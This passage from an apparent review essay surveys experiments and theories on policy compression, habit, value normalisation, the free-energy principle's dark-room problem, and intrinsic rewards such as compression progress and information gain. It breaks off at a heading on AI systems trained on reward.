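Wakhloo and colleagues also calculate the best code. If a feature has variance ω and the variances of all the features add up to Ω, the variance that the neural activity should devote to it is proportional to

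ω / (2pω + πΩ)

If two features have variances of 9 and 1, the best code after one example gives the first about six times as much variance as the second. After 100 examples, the ratio falls to 1.14. The less variable feature is less informative about the average task, so it is worth attending to only when there are enough examples to show how it matters. Compression here means giving a feature less variance rather than dropping it, so it isn't quite the same as saving bits.

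The formula closely predicted how well a readout of this kind would do on recordings from monkeys' visual areas. To test the predictions about learning, Wakhloo and colleagues analysed recordings from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions. After the fourth session, when performance had mostly levelled off, the number of dimensions rose and the correlation between single neurons and the rat's position and velocity fell, as the theory predicts. In the earlier sessions, which fit the theory less well, the correlation rose, and the number of dimensions devoted to position and velocity increased although the total fell. Wakhloo and colleagues suggest that the rats' initial codes were too far from the best ones for the theory to apply. Like the earlier bounds, their formula doesn't cover test stimuli whose statistics differ from those of the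 training stimuli, as when a coin moves after training. They leave that case for future work.

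## Do people and animals give up reward for simplicity?

An experimenter can test whether people value simplicity by offering them a simple policy and a complex one. If people choose the simple policy when both earn the same reward, they prefer simplicity. If they choose it even when it earns less, they are giving up reward, though perhaps only because they couldn't carry out the complex one. Experiments have shown more clearly that people prefer simplicity when rewards are equal than that they give up reward for it.

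### One key for several pictures

Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people online for three learning games. In each game, a picture appeared, the player had two seconds to press one of three keys, and the screen then showed whether the response had earned a point.

The second game tested the preference most directly. In its control version, each of the three pictures had its own key. In the other version, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. Either key earned a point every time. For those two pictures, people pressed the shared key more often than the other correct key, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.31 and 0.34. Cohen's d is the average preference divided by how much it varied from person to person. If the preferences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means that about 62% of people leaned towards the shared key.

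A player who always pressed the shared key would have scored on every trial with a policy complexity of 0 bits, so preferring that key didn't require giving up any reward. Compared with the control version, policies were slightly less complex (d = 0.20) and earned much more (d = 0.89). The result shows how people choose between equally rewarded keys, and it fits both a penalty on bits and a capacity limit. A penalty favours the shared key directly, while a limit favours it because someone with few bits can't use a different key for each picture without sometimes mixing them up.

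In the first game, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people responded wrongly to a rarer picture, they tended to press the common picture's key, although the other wrong key was just as likely to earn a point. The compression formula predicts this bias towards common actions, but the bias was small (d = 0.25 and 0.15).

In the third game, two of the three pictures had the same correct key, and the time limit dropped from two seconds to one. Policy complexity (d = 0.50) and reward (d = 0.49) both fell. With less time, people pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, where it was wrong, but they made no more of the corresponding mistakes on the other two.

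People lost reward here, but not by choice. A late response scored nothing and brought a warning about the bonus, so hurrying was a sensible way to earn points. If each bit takes time to use, a shorter deadline reduces capacity, and a pure reward maximiser with that capacity would behave the same way. Consistent with that assumption about time, people with more complex policies responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67.

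Lai and Gershman compared their theory with two rivals, standard reinforcement learning and a model that adds a limited working memory. Neither rival predicts a preference for the shared key, and both predict that people with more complex policies will respond faster. But several versions of the compression model fitted the data about equally well. Lai and Gershman preferred a version with both a capacity limit and a target for reward, because its simulated learning looked most like people's. The experiment therefore supports compression models in general but doesn't establish what drives the compression.

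Each person's policy complexity was fairly consistent from game to game, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. That could reflect a fixed capacity, or how much effort the person chose to make. Most people also earned less than the best possible score for their policy complexity, so compression doesn't account for all their mistakes. People may not always prefer simple policies, either. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that in some games without an explicit reward, people seek more control over their surroundings, which takes a more complex policy.

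### Leaving options out

An agent with many possible actions can also save effort by ignoring some of them. Liu and Gershman tested this with six pictures and seven keys. Each picture had one key that earned 1 point, and the keys for the other pictures lost 0.18. The seventh key always earned 0.2. Participants had half a second, one second or two seconds to respond, and they lost 1 point if they missed the deadline.

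Always pressing the safe key earns 0.2 points per trial and uses 0 bits. Guessing among the other six keys earns less than 0.02 points. Perfect play earns 1 point and uses 2.58 bits. A player who learns the keys for three of the pictures and presses the safe key for the rest earns 0.6 points and uses 1.79 bits. Ignoring three of the keys thus uses 0.79 fewer bits than perfect play but earns 0.4 points less.

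Liu and Gershman analysed data from 75 people, after excluding 26 who missed too many deadlines. With more time, people used more keys and more complex policies, pressed the safe key less often, and earned more. The number of keys they used correlated at 0.67 with their policy complexity. They had seen the correct keys before the test, so they had to remember them but not discover them by trial and error.

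Thirteen people earned much less than the safe key would have given them. Their policies had low complexity, yet they used six or seven different keys, and a simpler policy would have earned them more. Liu and Gershman suggest that these players misremembered what each key was worth, and simulations with such errors produced similar results. People can therefore have low policy complexity because they are confused about the rewards, not only because they are economising.

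Liu and Gershman also offer an explanation for why people tend to think first of options that are good in most situations. In simulations with 16 states and 32 actions, considering such options first helped most when the agent could consider only a few and had little information about its state. The advantage depended on the agent then making the best use of the options it had considered, and it disappeared under another procedure that corrected for some options coming to mind more often than others.

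### Dopamine and the cost of a choice

If the brain penalises complex policies, the penalty might appear in the signals that drive learning. Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, looked for it in recordings from five mice over 55 sessions. A striped pattern, sometimes barely visible, appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. Correct answers earned water, twice as much on one side as on the other, and the side with the larger reward changed between blocks of trials.

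The mice's rewards were close to the best possible for their policy complexity, with a median shortfall of 3.1%. When the pattern was faint, the mice favoured the side they chose more often overall, as the theory predicts. But a faint pattern gives any animal less information, so this behaviour could come from a limit on the senses rather than a preference for simplicity.

The dopamine results are more relevant to a preference. Gershman and Lak proposed that the reward prediction error that dopamine neurons signal also subtracts the information cost of the choice:

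δ = r − V − log [π(a|s) / P(a)]

where r is the reward and V is the expected reward. The last term is large when the animal makes a choice much more often for this stimulus than it does overall. In the recordings, dopamine responses to the outcome were smaller when this cost was higher, after allowing for the amount of water and the average reward for that choice. A reward would then do less to reinforce a choice that depended closely on the stimulus, so learning would drift towards simpler policies.

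This suggests a penalty inside the learning process, not just a limit on what the animal can do. But the proposed penalty correlated with the amount of water (0.53), because clear patterns lead both to stimulus-specific choices and to correct answers. A clear pattern also makes a mouse more confident of its reward, which would reduce the dopamine response even without a penalty on complexity. Including the average reward for each choice in the analysis should remove much of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. An experiment that made one side correct more often, while keeping the patterns equally clear, could separate the effect of the penalty from that of confidence.

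### Short programs and long routes

People sometimes prefer a short description of what to do over a short sequence of actions. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018) used a game called Lightbot, in which players write a program that makes a robot switch on all the lights in a small world of blocks. The basic instructions are to walk, jump, turn left, turn right and switch a light. Some players could also save up to four sequences of instructions and reuse each with a single command.

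Most of the puzzles involve a trade-off between the two kinds of efficiency. In one, the shortest route takes 46 actions, and the best program for that route has 29 instructions. Another route takes 87 actions, but its pattern repeats so often that a program of 22 instructions can describe it.

The analysis covered 164 people without programming experience. Those who could save sequences wrote shorter programs than those who couldn't, but their robots took more actions. This was true even of players who received no instructions about length and earned a fixed bonus for each puzzle.

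However, the bonus was fixed, so extra actions by the robot didn't reduce it, whereas the player had to drag each extra instruction into place. Players may simply have been saving themselves work. A comparison among people who couldn't save sequences partly avoids this problem. On two of the three puzzles designed for this test, players given no instructions about length wrote more repetitive solutions than players whose bonus depended on being brief. The repetitive solutions took longer to enter and had no advantage in the game. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that they were easier to hold in mind while planning. Still, 55% of the solutions from players given no instructions about length used the fewest possible actions, so the preference for regularity was modest.

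### Simple rules for recognising success

People can also simplify the rule they use to recognise a reward. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) asked students to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct response earned +1. In others, it produced an abstract image labelled as the goal at the start of that trial.

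In the first experiment, with 54 people, each block had between one and four different goal images. People learned less well as the number increased, even though only one goal mattered on any trial and the screen had just shown it. They learned best with ordinary points.

In the second experiment, 51 people saw eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, one feature identified the goals, such as every filled figure being a goal. In others, identifying the goals took more than one feature, as when they were a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. People learned the keys better, by about 8 percentage points, when the rule was simple (d = 0.54).

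The kind of simplicity that mattered here was the length of the rule, which was all that differed between the two kinds of block. Mutual information was the same in both. Half the figures were goals, so knowing whether a figure was a goal took 1 bit. The main task also had the same number of pictures and keys, so perfect play required the same policy complexity. The result fits the broader idea that short descriptions save mental resources, but policy compression alone doesn't predict it.

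Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold the goals in working memory, which leaves less room for learning the keys. With practice, they suggest, people form a simple rule and move it to long-term memory. Four more experiments, two of them reanalyses of earlier data, tested other explanations. For example, seeing the same goal images more often within a block didn't help by itself, but learning suffered if an image was a goal on some trials and not on others. People recognised the goals well even when they learned the keys poorly, so failing to notice success can't explain the results.

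People who identified goals faster also learned better, as the theory predicts, but this is only a correlation. Learning the keys may itself make people faster, because they can then expect to see the goal. In these experiments, a simple rule also helped people earn more reward, so nobody gave up reward for simplicity.

### Effort, memory and habit

Someone who thinks people maximise reward can reply that thinking takes effort, which people subtract from the points. A fixed penalty for pressing each key won't explain the preference for the shared key, because Lai and Gershman randomly varied which key was shared. The penalty would have to depend on how often the person pressed that key for other pictures. No fixed reward can express this, for the same reason that none could express the penalty on I(S;A) in the example of the red and green lights.

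Time is a more promising candidate. If common responses are faster and a fast response brings the next trial sooner, a player who favours common responses finishes earlier for the same pay. The time saved would be an ordinary reward that the experimenter failed to count. Running every trial at a fixed pace would remove this advantage, and any remaining preference for the shared key would need another explanation.

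A different challenge comes from *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025), which reanalyses seven data sets from 594 people. In most of the experiments, people learned which of three keys was correct for each of up to six pictures. Someone who learns from reward should avoid whichever of the two wrong keys has failed more often for that picture. People did so when there were only a few pictures. But in four of the five data sets that included six pictures, they did not avoid that key when there were six, and in two data sets they came to repeat their most frequent mistakes.

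Collins explains this with two processes, working memory and habit. Working memory stores the results of recent responses accurately, but it has limited room and forgets quickly. Habit links each picture to whichever key the person pressed, whether or not the response was correct, so it can't learn a good policy without working memory. At first, the person uses working memory to find the right key and presses it repeatedly. The habit then grows strong enough to continue after the memory fades. With six pictures, the person makes more mistakes when relying on working memory, and habit strengthens those responses too.

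This model fitted better than models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning, including versions that added policy compression. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* offers some support from a different task, in which people repeatedly chose among four options. A program that AI found to describe their choices replaced the chosen option's old value with each new reward, as a working memory would, instead of adjusting it gradually.

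The habits in Collins's models are specific to each picture, so they don't explain why people prefer a key that is correct for *other* pictures. But the models also include a tendency to repeat keys, whatever the picture. In Lai and Gershman's second game, people press the shared key often, so this tendency could produce that preference. Neither of the rival models Lai and Gershman tested predicts the preference, so their comparison doesn't rule out this simpler explanation. Time pressure would also strengthen the influence of habit if retrieving a memory takes longer than repeating an action.

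Habit and compression may not be true rivals, however. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, treat habit as a compressed summary of past behaviour. Their simulated agent has two neural networks. One produces a simple default policy π₀, and the other produces a control policy π that can override it. The agent maximises

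E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where R is the total reward. L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy, L(π|π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from it, and λ sets the weight of both. The default policy's role is to summarise what the control policy usually does, so, like Collins's habit, it can pick up an action simply because the agent often takes it.

In one simulation, the agent learned to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, but the cue indicated one place more often. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common place. Patients with damage to the front of the brain similarly head for familiar places instead of the one they were told to find. The agent also reproduced the difficulty people have naming the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. Its default policy just read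 the word. Given a choice between sets of these trials, the agent preferred the set with fewer conflicts between word and ink, much as people avoid demanding tasks.

These simulations show that a penalty on description length could produce both habits and an aversion to effort. They match general patterns from earlier research, but not the detailed choices of individuals, and they include no new experiments with people. After practice on related tasks, the agent with the penalty also generalised better, finding the shortest path to new goals in fewer attempts than an agent with the same two networks but no penalty.

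### When options meet new rivals

Experiments on how people value options test transfer more directly. In one design, people first learn about options in fixed groups and then choose between options from different groups. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalysed such an experiment with 800 people. In some pairs, the better option gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one gave 10 points 25% of the time. Other pairs had the same probabilities but gave only 1 point.

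The experimenters then paired the worse option from a 10-point pair with the better option from a 1-point pair. The first was worth 2.5 points on average and the second 0.75, yet people chose the first only 42% of the time. People seem to have remembered how good each option was compared with the option it was first paired with, rather than how many points it gave.

That memory was all they needed during learning. To choose well within a pair, a person has to know which option is better, but not whether the prize is 1 point or 10. Leaving the size of the prize out of memory does no harm until the pairs change. Lehnert and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated agents whose codes kept only what the best policy required.

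Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) found in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* that relative values help people learn but lead to irrational preferences later. If a person rescales every set of rewards to the same range, a difference of a tenth of a point is as easy to learn from as a difference of a whole point.

Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, explain this by efficient coding. A brain with a limited number of internal states for representing value does best with the kind of code the blowfly's eye uses, in which the response follows the proportion of values that are no higher than the present one. If the brain has to estimate this proportion from a few noisy memories, it should also become less sensitive when the range of values is wide.

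Efficient coding could lead to several different rules, and Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, tested two of them with 500 people. *Divisive normalisation*, a popular idea in the study of perception, divides each reward by the sum of the rewards on offer. *Range normalisation* gives the worst reward in the group a value of 0, the best a value of 1, and the others values in proportion:

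(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

The two rules make different predictions when the size of the group changes.

| Option | Rewards in its group | Divisive value | Range value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 14, 50 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 50 points | 14, 32, 50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 50 points | 14, 50, 86 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 86 points | 14, 86 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 86 points | 14, 50, 86 | 0.57 | 1 |

People valued the best option in a group of three no less than the equally good option in a pair, and if anything slightly more, whereas the divisive rule predicts they would value it less. They liked a 50-point option less if it had been the middle option than if it had been the best, as the range rule predicts. But among options that had been the best, they preferred those worth 86 points to those worth 50, so their values weren't entirely relative.

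The range rule also predicts too high a value for the middle option. It places 50 points halfway between 14 and 86, but people treated that option as only a little better than the worst. To match this, Bavard and Palminteri had to raise the range value to a power that averaged 2.97, which reduces the middle option's value from 0.5 to about 0.13. When they made the best option unavailable on some trials, people chose the middle one more often and valued it much more highly. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that people pay more attention to rewards they have chosen.

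Molinaro and Collins have a different explanation, which is that people get satisfaction from choosing the best available option. In their model, the value of an outcome is

ω × (1 if it was the best available, otherwise 0) + (1 − ω) × points

where ω is the weight a person gives to succeeding. In the data from 800 people, this model was the best description of about 34% of them, and range normalisation of 19%, with the rest divided among three other models. The average ω was 0.56, and people with a higher ω made more mistakes in the new pairing. The weight was also higher when people saw the results of both options, or learned one pair at a time. Conditions that made it easier to see which option was best thus led people to rely less on the points. The goal-based model also fitted better than range normalisation in a new experiment and a replication.

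The goal-based account also makes sense of Bavard and Palminteri's middle option. Choosing it counts as a success when the best option is unavailable, but as a failure, just like choosing the worst, when the best is available.

An efficient code could also place the middle option near the bottom if it reflected only the rewards that people obtained. In the ordinary groups of three, people chose the middle option about 7% of the time and the worst about equally often, so both would fall at the low end of the scale. But under such a code, the middle option's value should depend on how often people obtain it. People chose it on 48% of trials in one version of the later experiment and 67% in another, yet they valued it almost identically. That fits the goal-based account more easily, because in both versions people mostly chose the middle option when it was the best available.

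Efficient coding is therefore a plausible reason for people to use relative values, but it isn't clearly the best explanation of the values they use. The goal-based account doesn't require a limit on capacity. On this account, people still learn from reward, but part of that reward comes from their own sense of having succeeded rather than from the points.

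## Could efficient coding replace reward altogether?

Every explanation of people's choices so far assumes that some outcomes are better for the person than others, whether because of points, effort or a sense of success. The most radical efficient-coding claim drops that assumption and gives the agent only an informational goal.

### Minimising and maximising bits

Suppose the task of matching a button to a red or green light also includes a screen of static, which shows one of 16 patterns at random on each trial. The agent can look at the light, look at the screen or close its eyes. Here S includes both the light and the static.

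| Where the agent looks | I(S;Z) | Best average score per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| At the light | 1 bit | 1 |
| At the static | 4 bits | 0.5 |

Neither minimising nor maximising I(S;Z) alone leads the agent to look at the light. An agent can minimise it by closing its eyes, or by using the same codeword for everything it sees, since a constant code carries no information and mutual information can't be negative. An agent that maximises it watches the static forever and scores no better than one with its eyes closed. A capacity limit doesn't help the maximiser, because a bit about the static counts as much as a bit about the light.

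More sophisticated objectives can fail in similar ways. Some systems learn a representation by predicting their own next code. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove that this can leave an agent with a code that merges states requiring different actions. This code predicts its own labels well, and the data the agent collects while using it never refute it. Maximising the information between successive codes would at least rule out a constant code. They also describe an agent curious about which observations each hidden state produces. Even when it knows the rewards, it can prefer a worse action because that action leads to many different observations.

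### The dark room

The best-known attempt to explain all behaviour by an informational goal is the *free-energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here is a measure of how improbable an observation is under the agent's model m of the world:

surprise = −log₂ p(observation | m)

Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. An agent can lower free energy by changing its predictions to fit what it senses, or by acting so that what it senses fits its predictions.

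An obvious objection is that such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there. This *dark-room problem* applies to programs as well as animals. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) explains that an agent that prefers transitions it can predict with certainty would stay in the part of its environment it already knows best. To avoid this, the paper makes the agent prefer actions that it expects to improve its model.

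In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) point out that hunger is predictable in the room, so it would not necessarily drive an animal out. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying with eyes shut and predicting, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, reply that an unchanging room can still be surprising. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among 16 daylight scenes. Darkness then has a surprise of 6.6 bits and each daylight scene 4.0 bits, so the animal should leave the dark room. Friston and colleagues observe that some animals do live in caves. If a cave animal's model gives darkness 99% and divides the other 1% among the daylight scenes, darkness has a surprise of 0.01 bits and each daylight scene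 10.6 bits, so the animal should stay.

In this reply, the animal's needs are built into its expectations. A person expects to be warm and fed, finds hunger surprising, and looks for food to make the expectation come true. The most basic expectations come from evolution, and others are learned.

But these expectations have to resist evidence, or a few days in the dark would teach the animal to expect darkness. Sun and Firestone doubt that any expectation resists evidence in the right way. Even "I drink water when I'm thirsty" has exceptions, since people fast for religious reasons and go on hunger strike. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that expectations differ in *precision*, roughly the confidence the brain gives them. Expectations about the body start with high precision, but a hunger striker temporarily gives a political expectation even higher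 precision.

Sun and Firestone's deeper worry is that the theory can now explain anything. On this theory, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare these explanations to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty. Explanations based on reward have the same problem, as the bottle cap example showed.

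Christopher Thornton, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, makes a similar point with four imaginary robot cameras at a football match. All four minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, the first camera crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge. The second does nothing. The third avoids areas without texture and ends up in a back room, looking at a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees.

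Friston answers that selection would favour the camera whose model suited its environment. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that once a researcher has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, the theory makes definite predictions about what it will do. This defence is reasonable, but it requires the expectations, like a reward, to be fixed on other grounds before they can explain behaviour.

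Another reply appeals to curiosity. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent that minimises its long-term prediction error will explore, because what it learns outside will improve its later predictions. This could explain why an agent would leave the dark room, but not why it would then look for food instead of, say, counting leaves.

Reward maximisers can also face the dark-room problem. Chen describes an agent that gets a high internal reward from cleaning dirty clothes, and suggests that this high-reward state is the agent's "dark room".

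### Are the expectations rewards under another name?

To a large extent, they are. *Active inference* (2019), which compares reinforcement learning with the free-energy account of action, calls the contrast between rewards and prior preferences "in one sense" a false distinction. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, show how to translate between them. If R(s) is the reward in state s, the agent should expect to be in that state with probability

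C(s) ∝ exp[βR(s)]

where β measures how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. Suppose being fed has a reward of 1 and being hungry has a reward of 0. At β = 2, the agent expects to be fed 88% of the time. Anyone who knew these expectations could recover the reward, apart from an added constant, by taking logarithms and dividing by β.

The agent doesn't simply maximise that reward, however. It chooses actions to bring the states it predicts, Q, as close as possible to the states it prefers, C. This means minimising

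D(Q‖C) = −βE[R] − H(Q) + constant

so the agent values both reward and variety, which is the entropy of its future states. The difference can be surprising. If one action is certain to feed the agent and another feeds it 88% of the time, the second matches its preferences exactly and has a divergence of 0. The first has a divergence of 0.18 bits, so the agent prefers the gamble. A reward maximiser would take the certain meal.

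Da Costa and colleagues prove that this difference disappears as β grows without limit. The agent then maximises reward and uses variety only to break ties. For plans of more than one step, this holds for a version of the theory that works backwards from the last decision, but not for the standard version.

In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) consider the taste for variety an advantage. They suggest it explains why people like variety in chocolate bars more than in cars. Chocolate bars differ little in value, so variety influences the choice more.

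The theory combines something equivalent to reward with an informational term, entropy. No fixed reward can express the entropy term, for the same reason that none can express a penalty on policy complexity, so the theory is more than a restatement of reward maximisation. But it still needs the part equivalent to reward. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent that minimises free energy without having preferences only achieves a good fit between its model and its environment, so any concern for food has to come from preferences.

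Van de Cruys and colleagues would reject the question, since they see no essential difference between goals and predictions. But if they are right, we could just as accurately call the predictions goals.

Combining reward and information also requires deciding how much reward a bit of information is worth. Kandemir and Çelikok studied agents that add a bonus for what they expect to learn about an action's results. After N tries, the expected information is roughly proportional to 1/N, while the likely error in the action's estimated value is roughly proportional to 1/√N. Between the 100th try and the 10,000th, the bonus shrinks by a factor of 100, but the likely error shrinks by a factor of only 10. An agent that is unlucky with the best action early on may therefore stop trying it permanently.

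Taking the square root of the information and multiplying it by the range of possible future rewards corrects this. When the reward was fixed, the corrected agent's guarantee was still no better than that of an agent that explored according to its uncertainty about value. When an adversary chose new goals after seeing the agent's data, the corrected agent did better, because what it had learned didn't depend on any one goal. This is a good argument for seeking information when goals may change, but the agent still needs the goals.

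### Moving the eyes to make images easier to encode

*Active efficient coding* applies an informational goal to a narrower problem. In the classical theory, the brain adapts its code to whatever the eyes see. But an animal also chooses where to point its eyes, and some movements make the resulting images easier to encode.

*Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* (Triesch, 2013) describes a model of this process by Zhao and colleagues. One part of the model learns a sparse code for the images from two eyes. Another part is an ordinary reinforcement learner that turns the eyes towards or away from each other. Its only reward is how well the first part encodes the images. When both eyes point at the same spot, the two images are nearly the same, so a joint code can represent them more accurately. The model learned to align its eyes in this way without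 a target or a direct signal of when they were aligned, while also learning to represent the difference between the two images. Lonini and colleagues later confirmed the result on a real robot.

Barbier, Teulière and Triesch (2025), in *A spiking neural network for active efficient coding*, built a version of active efficient coding with artificial neurons that communicate by brief impulses. Familiar patterns cause more inhibition in this network, so it produces fewer impulses, and the reward depends on that reduction. They taught the network to follow a moving target and to keep a rotating one steady. They acknowledge that a carefully designed external reward could give better results.

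These models also face the dark-room problem, because an agent could make its images very easy to encode by closing its eyes or staring at a blank wall. Triesch suggests two solutions. The first is to have a separate attention mechanism choose what to look at and let efficient coding determine how to look at it, but this introduces a second source of motivation. The second is to judge the ease of encoding relative to how much information the image contains. This makes the blank wall less attractive, but it gives the agent no reason to watch a predator rather than an equally complex bush.

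Triesch also proposes, without testing the idea, that the same mechanism could help infants learn to speak and young birds learn to sing. A young bird would first learn a code for its father's song. The more its own sounds resembled that song, the easier they would be to encode, and so the more rewarding. But if the bird sang too much before learning that song, its code would adapt to its own noises and it would find those rewarding instead.

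Active efficient coding is a convincing account of how a visual system might calibrate itself without a teacher. But the agent still maximises expected total reward, which now comes from its own sensory code instead of from food or points.

### Rewarding improvement in the code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *compression progress*, which helped inspire active efficient coding, avoids both the dark room and the static. It rewards the agent for improving its code rather than for having an efficient one. As Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, define it, the reward is the number of bits saved when the agent's compressor updates:

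reward = L(history, old compressor) − L(history, new compressor)

L is the total length of the description, and both compressors must describe the same history. Suppose an agent has made 100 observations of one of three things: darkness, the 16-pattern static, or a light that alternates between red and green. Its old compressor already expects darkness but treats the light as random. Stating the rule that the light alternates takes, say, 5 bits.

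| What the agent watches | Old length | New length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Static | 400 bits | 400 bits | 0 |
| Alternating light | 100 bits | 5 bits | 95 |

There is nothing to learn from the darkness, and no agent can learn to predict the static, so only the light brings a reward. Once the agent knows the rule, it has to find something else to learn. There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) reviews studies which found that adults and four-year-olds prefer tasks on which their performance is improving.

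Compression progress explains curiosity better than the other proposals do. As a replacement for reward, it has the same weakness as other measures that count bits, because a pattern in the wallpaper can score as high as one in the movements of prey.

### Which rewards lead to exploration?

Even if the aim is only to learn about the world, rewarding an agent for signs of learning can go wrong. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Or it can keep playing with the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. It can hear the alarm either way.

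Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if its records could be used to simulate what the other would have observed, whichever possible world is real. By this definition, inspecting explores strictly better than playing. An agent that inspects knows the rule and can therefore simulate the display, but an agent that plays can't simulate the inspection, because the alarm might still ring after any length of silence.

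Several well-known rewards nevertheless favour playing:

- A reward for surprising observations favours the display, however little or much the agent discounts the future.
- A bonus for rarely seen observations also does so, if the agent adds up its bonuses over at least 64 steps.
- *Empowerment*, a reward for being able to influence future observations, favours the display because the agent's buttons affect the digits.

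An agent rewarded for information gain, the reduction in its uncertainty about which world it is in, prefers inspecting to playing if it discounts the future. If it doesn't discount and has unlimited time, it has no preference, because both choices eventually yield 2 bits on average. Playing also yields this information because the agent becomes more and more certain that a silent alarm will never ring.

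A different weakness of rewarding changes in belief is that an agent can get more reward by learning less in several small steps than by learning more at once. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, and the reward at each step is the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities. An agent that learns at once which world is real gets 1.875. An agent that rules out half the remaining worlds at each of three steps gets 1 each time, or 3 in total, but still has two possible worlds left. Information gain ranks these options correctly, at 4 bits for the first and 3 bits for the second.

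Viteri and colleagues prove that maximising total information gain selects a policy that explores completely, if one exists, when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability from the start. They found no such guarantee for compression progress. In an example with two buttons, one of the policies that maximise compression progress explores less well than it could. They leave open whether this would still happen if the compressor knew which worlds were possible.

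These results concern policies that already maximise each reward, so they don't show how well an agent would learn those policies. Still, they show that an informational goal must be chosen as carefully as any other reward.

### Agents that choose their own goals

In *Subjective functions*, Samuel Gershman, who co-wrote several of the policy compression studies, proposes an agent that keeps choosing new goals for itself, instead of pursuing a reward fixed in advance or an efficient code. He asks what rule the agent should use to choose them.

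Once the agent has chosen a goal, such as reaching the end of a maze, it gets a reward of 1 for being there and learns in the ordinary way. If it also chose its goals by how much reward they would bring, it would pick the nearest easy goal again and again. Gershman's rule is to choose the goal with the highest *expected prediction error*:

U = V − V̂

V is the reward the agent can actually expect from pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that reward. If V for a maze is 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 0.2, U is 0.7, so the maze is attractive. Once the agent has mastered the maze, V̂ is also 0.9, U is 0, and the agent moves on. An impossible maze has a U of 0 from the start. Declaring everything rewarding would raise U only briefly, because the agent's estimates would soon rise to match.

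The rule resembles compression progress in that the agent loses interest in what it has mastered. But many versions of learning progress count errors of either sign, so an agent might seek out unpleasant surprises. Gershman's agent seeks only results better than it expected.

Some of the evidence comes from Chu and Schulz's study of four- and five-year-olds. When told to fetch a pencil from a wall, most children took one within easy reach. When invited to play a game to get the pencil, they tended to jump for a high one. Jumping made the pencil harder to get, but it was a good way for the children to find out how high they could jump. Adults do similar things. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who set a record in 2014 for visiting 46,495 pubs.

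Other evidence is less convincing. In one experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that always gave food, as long as coloured lights told them in advance whether food was coming. People at risk of Huntington's disease, however, often avoid a genetic test. Gershman explains the first result by supposing that the pigeons underestimated the reward, and the second by people's tendency to be too optimistic. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory can predict either seeking or avoiding information, depending on the estimate, so testing it requires measuring the estimate separately. Gershman leaves such quantitative tests to future experiments, and also leaves open whether the method works when there are very many possible goals.

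The rule itself also has a problem. To choose a goal by its expected prediction error, an agent has to know that its estimate is too low, but an agent that knew this could raise the estimate. Gershman's derivation avoids the problem by holding the estimate fixed, or letting it change slowly, while the agent calculates the error. A practical version would need a way to guess where its estimates are likely to be wrong.

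Gershman acknowledges that the scheme can be rewritten as an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem by including the agent's internal condition in the state, so it doesn't refute reward maximisation as a mathematical framework. It challenges the idea that a designer or evolution has to specify each goal beforehand. Gershman notes that an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't survive for long, so evolution still limits which goals animals can have.

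## What does the dispute mean for AI systems trained on reward?

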